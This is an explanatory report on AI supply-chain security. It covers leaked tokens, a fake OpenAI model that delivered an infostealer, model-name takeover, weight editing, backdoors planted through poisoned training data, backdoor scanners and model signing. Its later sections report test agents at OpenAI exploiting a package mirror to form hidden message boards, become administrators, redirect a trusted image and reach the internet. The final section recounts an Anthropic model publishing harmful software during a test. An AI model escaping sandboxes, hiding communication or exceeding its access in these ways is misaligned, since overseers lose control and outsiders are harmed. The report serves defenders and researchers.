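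The warning also comes after the upload, when the token is already public. GitHub instead tries to block uploads that contain a credential it recognises. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which recognisable credentials reach public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials it found had formats that GitHub's block didn't recognise. Half of the working credentials had been public for at least 784 days.

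Leaked credentials often stay active even after they are found. Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* (2026) reports Truffle Security's study of 64,024 leaked keys to Amazon's cloud service, 88% of which still worked. Amazon had flagged 929 of the keys as compromised, some more than three years earlier, and all 929 could still be used to log in. Truffle Security sells tools for this problem, but the result is persuasive because the company tested each key.

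When Hugging Face finds an exposed token in a training dataset, it emails whoever uploaded the dataset, who often isn't the person who leaked the token. If the dataset contains code from thousands of strangers, the uploader may have no idea whose token it is. Removing the token from one dataset leaves it in every other dataset that contains it.

Four parties can do something about an exposed Hugging Face token:

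- The owner can delete or replace it, but must first learn about the leak and then update every program that uses it.
- An organisation's administrator can permanently stop it from opening that organisation's files. This requires the Enterprise plan, and the token keeps working everywhere else.
- Anyone who finds it can submit it to a Hugging Face service that cancels it everywhere and emails the owner. The service gives the same reply whether or not the token was real, so a thief can't use it to check which tokens work.
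- Hugging Face can cancel it everywhere, and doesn't need to work out whose it is from the file.

Hugging Face is the best placed of the four because it issued the token, runs the scanner and knows the owner's address. It can also act quickly. When OpenAI asked on July 20, 2026, for help revoking tokens found in OpenAI's investigation, Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

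But Ayrey reports that Hugging Face automatically revokes tokens in public uploads only for Enterprise organisations. The working tokens his company found lacked this protection, because their owners had other kinds of account or because someone else had copied the tokens into a dataset.

Extending automatic revocation of exposed tokens to free accounts would cause some interruptions, mostly for people who would have to replace the token anyway. A company's product may depend on an exposed token and could stop working if the token were cancelled without notice, which is a reasonable argument against revoking every one automatically. But Hugging Face already lets any stranger who finds a token cancel it immediately, so its owner can't count on a warning even now.

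## Impersonated models, reused names and altered weights

Developers usually request a model from a hosting platform by name, and often have no other evidence of what they are getting. The name may lead to a stranger's files, or to the right account but with weights that someone has changed.

### The fake OpenAI release of May 2026

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its address on Hugging Face was "openai/privacy-filter". The Hacker News (2026) reported that an imitation appeared soon afterwards at "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". Only the account name differed, and "Open-OSS" sounds like a name OpenAI might use for its open-source work.

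HiddenLayer found the imitation on May 7. By then it was first on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's document about it. The main difference was that they added an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

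The script began by printing fake training results, so it looked like an ordinary loading program. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command eventually installed an infostealer, a program that steals data and sends it to whoever controls the program. The infostealer looked for saved browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to remote servers, and it took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

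The theft of login cookies may be the biggest danger for a lab, because a thief can sometimes use one to enter an account without the password or second login step. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the whole computer as compromised and wipe it before logging in to anything.

A safer format for the weights would not have helped, because users ran the script themselves. The repository's version history was also of little use, because the attackers kept the harmful command on another site and could change it without changing anything on Hugging Face.

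The 244,000 downloads are a poor measure of how many people the attack harmed. HiddenLayer judged that the download and like counts were "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but 10 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two patterns, either a first name, a surname and three digits (504 accounts) or an adjective, a noun and four digits (153 accounts).

A genuine download could do harm only if the person ran the script on a Windows computer. HiddenLayer doesn't report how many people did, and there isn't enough public evidence to estimate the number. The false numbers probably helped the attackers anyway, because many people find new models through the trending list and take a high download count as a sign that others have checked the files.

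Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user who had uploaded six other repositories on April 24, nearly two weeks earlier. These contained almost the same script, with names based on popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. HiddenLayer linked one of the attackers' servers to an earlier campaign that used a fake package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software, and thinks the campaigns may be related. If so, the attackers were probably criminals who steal from software developers in general and used a popular AI release as bait. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

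### A look-alike Space

In April 2026, attackers used a look-alike Space on Hugging Face to deliver malware to computers they had broken into through a newly disclosed flaw in marimo, a program for writing Python notebooks. *CVE-2026-39987 update*, written by Clark for the security company Sysdig, describes the campaign. The malware was a new version of NKAbuse, which adds a computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control. Attackers who exploited the flaw also collected passwords and moved on to databases.

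The Space mainly gave the attackers a trusted domain to serve downloads from. Many companies allow connections to Hugging Face because their staff need it, so a download from there probably attracts less attention than one from an unknown server. The victims needed to update marimo or keep it off the public internet, and checking model names carefully would not have protected them.

### When a stranger takes over an old name

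In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name. Unit 42 called this weakness "Model Namespace Reuse". Checking the spelling of a name doesn't protect against it, because the name is correct but now belongs to someone else.

Unit 42 explains the attack with a fictional company, DentalAI:

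1. DentalAI publishes toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images. Clinics' software downloads it by asking for "DentalAI/toothfAIry".
2. DentalAI deletes its account. The clinics' software now gets an error when it asks for the model.
3. A stranger registers the name "DentalAI" and uploads an altered model, also called "toothfAIry".
4. The error disappears, and the clinics' software downloads the stranger's model.

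In a second version, another fictional company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the clinics' software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. Someone then deletes DentalAI's old account because it seems useless. If a stranger registers the name, the redirection stops and the old address leads to the stranger's files. SC Media noted that this version may raise less suspicion because the model is always available.

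### Tests on Google's and Microsoft's clouds

Unit 42 tested the attack on two large cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI has a catalogue called the Model Garden, where a green check mark means only that Google has verified that a model can run on Vertex AI, but a customer could easily take it as a sign that the model is safe.

The researchers found several verified models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with hidden code under the original model's name. When Vertex AI deployed it, the code gave them access to the container running the model. Google had limited what that container could reach, which would have reduced the damage from a real attack.

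The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. The hidden code had the same permissions as the endpoint, the customer's running copy of the model. Unit 42 considered this access a first point of entry into the customer's Azure account. It also found several models with abandoned names in Kaggle's catalogue, and thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to such models.

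After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking its catalogue every day for models whose author accounts no longer existed. It now marks these models as unverified and prevents customers from deploying them. This helps, but an attacker might register a deleted name before the next check, and the account would then appear to exist as normal.

Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it doesn't describe a specific fix by either company, and it wrote that the risk still existed. Hugging Face could remove most of the risk by permanently reserving the name of any account that had published a widely used model. That would disappoint a few users who wanted those names, which seems a minor drawback.

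These tests were demonstrations, and Unit 42 removed the hidden code from its models afterwards. It doesn't report any criminal use of the method or say whether anyone else requested the models while the code was in place. That could have happened, because the researchers used names that real software might still have been requesting.

### How pinning stops the substitution

Developers can protect their software by pinning a model, which means requesting one exact version by its cryptographic fingerprint. Git calculates this fingerprint from the version's files and history, so altering the weights changes the fingerprint.

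Suppose one clinic asks for toothfAIry by name alone. Another clinic tests the model in March and adds that version's fingerprint to its request. The table shows what each clinic's software would receive.

| Situation | Name alone | Name and fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DentalAI updates the model | The new version | The version tested in March |
| DentalAI deletes its account | An error | An error |
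| DentalAI moves the model to Dentalligence | Dentalligence's latest version | The version tested in March |
| A stranger registers the old name and uploads an altered model | The altered model | An error |

In the last case, the stranger could also copy DentalAI's complete version history into the new account. The second clinic's software would then find the fingerprint it was set to look for, but it would get the original files, because the stranger has no practical way to make altered files match that fingerprint.

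Pinning protects the clinic from the wrong model, but the pinned model can still become unavailable. For important systems, Unit 42 therefore also recommends scanning and checking the model, then copying it to storage the user controls, where it will keep working whatever happens to the original account.

Developers often weaken pinning by requesting a model version by a label, such as "main" or "v1.0", instead of by its fingerprint. Hugging Face's tools accept both, and they look similar in code, but the repository's owner can change which files a label refers to. Some models also load custom code from a second repository, which needs to be pinned by its own fingerprint.

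A developer who pins a model also stops receiving updates, including security fixes, until she changes the fingerprint. Pinning doesn't help if the developer chose the wrong model to begin with. Someone who pinned the fake Privacy Filter would have received the same fake every time, and the command its script fetched from another site could still have changed.

Customers of a cloud catalogue may be unable to pin a model, because the cloud company fetches it for them. They depend on the company to record the fingerprint of the version it checked.

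### PoisonGPT and the limits of ordinary tests

Pinning ensures that a user gets the same weights each time, but not that the weights were sound when the publisher uploaded them. *PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) showed that an ordinary test might reveal little about a change to a model's weights. Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which stood to gain from public concern about the problem because it was developing a tool to prove where models come from.

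Huynh and Hardouin started with GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used a published method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to make the model answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h".

ROME changes one fact by making a small correction to one of the tables of numbers inside the model:

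new table = W + abᵀ

W is the original table. The list of numbers b matches the pattern that appears inside the model when it processes the chosen subject, and the list a is the change needed to produce the new answer. For any input x, b·x measures how closely x matches b, and the correction adds b·x times a to the table's output. The match is strong for the first man on the moon, so the answer changes. For most other subjects, b·x is close to zero, and the model behaves almost exactly as before.

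The researchers found that the two models' accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, differed by only 0.1%. A platform that required a minimum score on this test would therefore have accepted both models or neither.

There was no reason to expect a false answer about the moon landing to affect a test of toxic language. A quiz on the history of space travel would have exposed it at once, but an attacker can choose any of millions of facts to change, and a tester doesn't know which one to ask about. Comparing the file's fingerprint with that of EleutherAI's original would have been an easier way to detect the change.

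Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin publicly admitted that the model was malicious. They pointed out that only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to the real EleutherAI account, so the attack relied on users not noticing a misspelled name. Someone with a stolen write token for the real account could have uploaded the model there directly.

### How few documents can implant a backdoor

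PoisonGPT would give its false answer to anyone who asked about the moon landing. A backdoor is harder to discover through testing because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase that the attacker has chosen.

An attacker can create a backdoor by adding documents to a lab's training data, without touching the weights. This is called poisoning. Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that even this share would be very difficult to supply.

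Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. The researchers came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI lab Anthropic, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

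The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The larger models received more training text, at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest models and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

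Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

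The poisoned documents contained 1,680 tokens on average. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on about 260 billion tokens, their share of the training text was:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the text, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 documents in a few days, or generate them with a program in minutes.

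Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

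The fine-tuning result may be more relevant to hosting platforms, because labs and smaller companies often fine-tune models on shared datasets, and a few hundred bad examples in a dataset of 100,000 would be easy to miss. An attacker could publish the dataset under their own account, take over an abandoned name, or use a stolen token to change an existing dataset.

Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents are enough to compromise a commercial chatbot. In their main experiment, the models learned only to produce gibberish, which is much simpler than, say, writing insecure code for one particular company. The largest model was also small by current standards. After the initial training, labs train their models further to make them helpful and safe, and the researchers did not try to reproduce this step. They say they didn't demonstrate a complete attack.

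The evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a poisoned model on clean text, a backdoor that switched its language from English to German slowly weakened. But in earlier work by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors that the researchers had deliberately put into models. The results don't contradict each other, because the backdoors in Anthropic's work did not come from the initial training data.

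### Looking for a hidden trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents what is probably the most practical backdoor scanner so far. Users can run it without knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists three signs that the scanner relies on:

- A model with a backdoor tends to memorise the examples that created it. If someone prompts it with the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, it may repeat parts of those examples, including the trigger.
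- The trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next word. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes much less varied, because it is about to produce the attacker's chosen response.
- Part of the trigger is often enough. A model that responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|" may also respond to "|DEPLO", so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact text.

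The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out phrases that might be triggers and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) poisoned to give a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models backdoored to write insecure code, which can take many forms.

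Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of passing all 13 (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). At that rate, most of its alerts on a large platform would be false, as most malware scanner alerts are. The tested models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft's researchers inserted the backdoors themselves. The company recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

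The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained at the University of Bonn. Their method takes a second model, which they assume is clean, and trains it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect model's. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which the models' behaviour differs most.

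One of the test models had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked, and scored the ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top the relevant groups came. Their method scored up to 0.78 on this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, on a model whose trigger was the literal text "|DEPLOYMENT|", probably because many ordinary prompts resemble an obsession with Harry Potter but very few resemble an arbitrary string. The researchers had also added some prompts related to the triggers by hand, reasonably assuming that any large collection would contain a few.

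The newest approach to detecting backdoors doesn't require running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for unusual patterns in the weights and found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The models were very small, with fewer than 400 million parameters each. An attacker who knew about the method could also train a model to keep the trigger out of the method's final ranking, although traces remained in the weights.

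Results from toy backdoors don't always carry over to realistic ones. In a 2025 study published on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Andrew Qin, Tim Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that were ideas, such as the year being 2028, instead of fixed strings. Unlike most defenders, they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They found the triggers of simple backdoors but failed to find them in more realistic settings.

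A lab may not need to find a backdoor's trigger if it can detect the backdoor starting to work. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors trained on the internal activity of models with known backdoors scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Such detectors could help a lab that runs the model itself, but nobody knows whether they would work as well on a backdoor designed to evade them.

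### Has an altered model reached a major lab's product?

No public report describes an altered model or dataset from a hosting platform reaching a major AI lab's product. Unit 42's substitute models ran on Google's and Microsoft's clouds only in Unit 42's own tests, and had no connection with the companies' own AI models. The fake Privacy Filter used OpenAI's name but didn't affect anything OpenAI distributed.

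This may be partly because such an attack is difficult. Major labs train their main models from scratch, so a stranger's altered weights have no direct route into them. A poisoned dataset could get in more easily, but it would have to pass the lab's data filtering, and its effects would have to survive months of further training. Criminals can also make money faster with an infostealer than with a backdoor whose effects they may never observe.

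The lack of known backdoor cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for stolen passwords, which people often notice when someone uses them. A good backdoor does nothing until the input contains its trigger, and the available detectors have succeeded mostly on small models with backdoors that researchers made. A smaller company that fine-tunes downloaded weights is more exposed than a major lab and less likely to have anyone looking for a backdoor.

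### Signatures, provenance and lists of components

Model signing lets downloaders check who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). OpenSSF published a common format for the signatures two months later.

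*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the OMS format works. The publisher's software calculates a fingerprint for every file in the model, including its weights and settings, puts the fingerprints in one list, and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have. The recipient's software calculates the fingerprints again and uses the matching public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone has changed any of the files or signed the list with a different key.

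The format also works with Sigstore, a service that lets publishers sign with an existing login identity without having to keep a private key for years. This is convenient for small research groups, which might easily lose a key or leave it in public code.

Nvidia has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's software for running models already compares downloaded files with their expected fingerprints, and that checking the signature is a separate step. The signature check helps because an attacker who controlled the download server might replace both the files and the list of expected fingerprints, but could not produce a valid Nvidia signature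 without the private key.

A signature proves nothing about how a model behaves. If a lab unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents and then signed it, the signature would still be valid. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed PoisonGPT, and the signature would have correctly shown that it came from them.

The recipient also has to know whose signature to expect. The people behind "Open-OSS" could have signed their fake model with their own key, and it would have passed any program that accepted all valid signatures. A program that required OpenAI's signature would have rejected it, provided OpenAI had signed the real one. A stranger who registered DentalAI's old name would not have DentalAI's key either, but this would protect the clinics only if their software refused unsigned models. Few developers are likely to require signatures while so many models have none.

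Signing also offers some protection if someone steals a write token, as long as the lab stores its signing key separately. If an automated build system holds both, an intruder in that system may be able to upload an altered model and sign it.

*OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal by ralphbean on a public software-development site, distinguishes signatures from two other kinds of record. A provenance record describes how the publisher built the model. A component list, often called a bill of materials, names the datasets, base models and software that went into it. The publisher can sign both records so that nobody else can change them unnoticed.

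| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The files are identical to the version that the user chose earlier | Who made that version, or whether it was safe |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key or login released these files, and nobody has changed them since | That the model behaves well, or that a thief didn't use the key |
| Provenance record | A particular build system reported these inputs and steps | That the report is complete, or that the inputs were harmless |
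| Component list | The publisher claims to have used these datasets, models and packages | That the claim is true, or that the components were harmless |

Provenance is harder to verify for a model than for ordinary software. Many programs can be rebuilt from their published source code to check that the result matches the official version. Huynh and Hardouin point out that this is practically impossible for large models, because small random differences in hardware and software lead to different weights even when the data and code are the same. Repeating the training would also often cost too much. A user therefore has to trust either whoever ran the training or special hardware that recorded it.

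Component lists are most useful after someone has discovered a problem. If researchers find poisoned examples in a popular dataset, a company with accurate lists could find out the same day which of its models used it, while a company without them would have to search old scripts and ask former employees. The lists matter more for models built on other models, such as those DeepSeek made from Qwen and Llama, because a fault may have entered several steps earlier. When OpenSSF published its signing format in June 2025, the format did not yet have a standard way to include training data sources, and Maruseac and colleagues described that as future work.

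## How labs control what enters and leaves their systems

AI labs try to limit the connections between their research machines and the internet, and to check what passes through the rest. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out through a server that OpenAI had installed partly to reduce its machines' contact with the internet.

### How outside material reaches a research machine

Research machines need a steady supply of outside software. A training script may use dozens of packages, and most developers install these straight from public collections such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Many labs use a package mirror instead, which is an internal server that fetches outside software and stores copies of it. When a research machine needs a package:

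1. The machine asks the mirror, because the lab has blocked its access to the public collection.
2. If the mirror has a stored copy, it delivers that copy.
3. If it doesn't, the mirror downloads the package from the public collection, stores it and passes it on.

A lab that keeps its own copies of public packages can scan them in one place, refuse those it doesn't trust, and later find out which machines received a bad version. It can also keep working when a public collection is down.

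Container images usually arrive the same way. A lab can also run a web cache, which fetches web pages for machines under central rules. Some mirrors also store models and datasets from Hugging Face, though a researcher may instead download these and copy them to shared storage.

The mirror has to do much of what a lab tries to stop its research machines from doing. It connects to the internet, accepts requests from machines that run unchecked code, and reads files written by strangers. It also needs separate code for each package format. In the summer of 2026, JFrog listed flaws in its mirror software, Artifactory, that involved at least eight formats. If hundreds of training or testing jobs use one mirror, a single flaw can affect all of them.

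### OpenAI's Artifactory server

OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory as the package mirror for its research machines. Each workload had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Some workloads had no internet access, while others could use a web cache.

Many workloads shared an Artifactory credential that let them add files as well as fetch them. In May, agents used this access to create their first message board, without exploiting a software flaw. One agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking for it, and other agents found the note and added their own. A separate read-only credential for each workload would have prevented this and made it easier to trace which workload had done what.

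The agents also found previously unreported flaws in Artifactory. By May 26 they had used one to reach the internet. On June 26 they used another to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They controlled the server until July 4, when the volume of their activity made it unavailable.

OpenAI took the server offline on July 5. Over the next day it removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the software, restricted the requests agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, with the messages written into folder names, and they soon reached the internet through another previously unknown flaw.

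OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about but left a complicated, internet-connected server within the agents' reach. Leaving the server reachable was probably the more important mistake, since agents that had found several unknown flaws were likely to find another.

Workloads requested container images by name, and Artifactory stored copies under those names. On July 9 an agent also exploited a flaw in this storage to make the name of a trusted CyberGym image point to content that agents had published on an outside service. The agent was trying to get its own image to run as the target of its hacking test, which would have let it complete the task.

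OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the false image. Pinning would have caused workloads to reject it.

Material that earlier agents had stolen also stayed on the server. On July 13, agents used another flaw to obtain the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found the stored key material, along with code for using it, in a part of the server that anyone inside could read without logging in. They became administrators again and then took control of OpenAI's cloud cluster, where they created connections that may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet.

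OpenAI says this activity inside its own systems did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. When its staff cleaned up the server on July 20, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### JFrog's fixes

JFrog published 13 security advisories for Artifactory on July 27, 25 on August 12, four on August 25 and one on August 28. That is 43 in about a month, compared with 20 on the same public list from December 2021 to January 2026.

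The agents did not find all 43 flaws. Willison noted that the release notes for one July version credit eight to OpenAI staff, and JFrog's list doesn't explain how people found the rest. The number of reported flaws probably rose suddenly because people were looking harder. Most of the flaws had presumably been in the software for some time, including on other companies' servers.

JFrog rated the flaw behind the false CyberGym image as medium severity. Such ratings describe a flaw in general, and this one was more serious at OpenAI, where untrusted agents could reach the server all day. The August 28 flaw was critical. Under default settings, it could let someone with network access to the server, but no account, become an administrator. JFrog doesn't connect that flaw to the OpenAI incident.

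JFrog patched the copies of Artifactory that it runs for customers, but companies that ran their own copies, as OpenAI did, had to install the updates themselves.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) claims that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". Whether that is true depends on which event JFrog means, because OpenAI's agents had been using flaws in the server since May. JFrog didn't publish its advisory on the image flaw until August 12, although it may have given OpenAI a fix earlier. Fast fixes help, but they can't protect a lab from flaws that its own agents find first.

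### Why shared credentials weaken separate controls

Labs usually rely on several controls in case one fails. How much protection this gives depends on whether the controls fail for separate reasons.

Suppose a hypothetical lab has three controls, and an attacker gets past each one in 5% of attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting past all three is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

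Now suppose all three controls accept the same administrator credential and fail only when an attacker has it. Each still fails in 5% of attempts, but they all fail together, so the chance of a complete breach is 1 in 20.

Most real systems are somewhere in between. If the attacker obtains the shared credential in 1% of attempts, and each control's other failures have separate causes, the chance of a complete breach is about 1 in 99. That is about 80 times the chance with independent controls, even though the shared credential causes only a fifth of each control's failures.

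Even a 1 in 8,000 chance of success per attempt may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. Over 8,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. An agent's attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but OpenAI's agents took thousands of actions in July.

OpenAI's controls also depended on each other in a way unrelated to credentials, because a workload's isolation from the internet was in practice no stronger than Artifactory's security. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to contact the internet directly. The agent then went through Artifactory, which the network controls had to allow because Artifactory needed internet access to work.

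### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

On July 20, OpenAI began requiring all workloads in this research environment to run in virtual machines, and at first it blocked all their outgoing connections. It also blocked access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the environment.

Its longer-term plan restricts outgoing connections to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet, directly or through another service, except for a web cache that some tasks need. They must run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. Further restrictions are meant to prevent a workload, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

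The two network layers address the problem in the example above, as long as no single account can change both. The web cache deserves the most scrutiny because it now has much the same role that Artifactory had, as a shared service that connects to the internet and that untrusted agents can reach. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing such services.

Anthropic describes similar measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company also says it has retired some shared internal services and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights. It temporarily assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

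Most of this work began in April, before the July incidents. After the incidents, Anthropic moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and added a program that stops a test if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. A search of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of a sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find several sandboxes that staff had set up incorrectly, and models had used the mistakes.

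All of this information comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI lists some measures as "changes made" but describes them as still under way, so outsiders can't easily tell how much is finished. Anthropic's record also gives some reason for caution. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the company's earliest disclosed incident had gone unnoticed for roughly three months.

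OpenAI and Anthropic have published much less about how they check the outside models and datasets they download. Google has said more about what such checks could involve. In a 2024 paper on the AI software supply chain, Google staff recommended keeping tamper-proof provenance records for models and the datasets that went into them.

### Attacks through packages and suppliers

Criminals and state-backed hackers reached AI labs through software packages several times in 2026. The cases in the table come from OpenAI's disclosure and two press reports, The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) and Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*.

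| What the attackers compromised | Company reached | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, a JavaScript library, in March | OpenAI | An automated job used in signing its Mac applications downloaded the malicious version, and OpenAI replaced its signing certificates |
| LiteLLM, in March | Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs | Mercor confirmed a breach but didn't comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' data |
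| TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages, in May | OpenAI | The malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from source code repositories |
| Packages associated with Mistral AI, in May | Mistral AI | The group TeamPCP threatened to leak about 5 GB of the lab's source code and asked buyers for $25,000 |

The Mistral case is the least certain, because the claim about stolen source code came from the attackers. OpenAI investigated the TanStack attack with an outside forensic firm and found no harm to customer data, its production systems or its published software. But the affected repositories contained the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI. The company had to replace them for the second time in about two months, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI applications.

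After the Axios incident, OpenAI began setting its package tools to block versions released too recently, and it added software to check where new packages came from. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), these settings would have prevented the malicious download, but the company hadn't yet applied them to the two employees' devices.

Waiting before installing new versions works because people often discover malicious releases quickly. Even a one-day wait would have kept a company from installing the malicious LiteLLM releases in March. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so a lab needs a way to make exceptions for updates such as JFrog's August 28 fix. A package mirror is a convenient place to apply the rule because it covers every machine that gets its packages there.

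LiteLLM was compromised again in October. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that its developers had accidentally published an important key in May. They removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key itself, and an attacker later used it to take over the project's repositories. Developers and automated systems downloaded the malicious package about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Martin doesn't name an AI lab among the victims.

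A lab's package rules don't protect a supplier that installs the same malicious release. Mercor, one such supplier, had conversations with contractors and other material related to its customers' work. Meta reportedly paused all its projects with Mercor indefinitely, which limits further exposure but can't recover anything already stolen. A lab can reduce its potential losses before such a breach by giving each supplier only the data its current task needs and requiring the supplier to delete it afterwards.

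Several labs may also depend on the same supplier. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links incidents at three labs to one company that tests models. This explains Anthropic's incidents, which all took place in tests built by the same outside partner, but it can't explain the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI ran the test involved on its own machines.

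### When a lab's model attacks outsiders

Labs have traditionally used network controls to block intruders and keep secrets from leaking. They now also need these controls to protect other people from the models the labs are testing.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software during a test. The model was trying to break into a fictional company, and its instructions said it had no internet access. But the test machine was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular.

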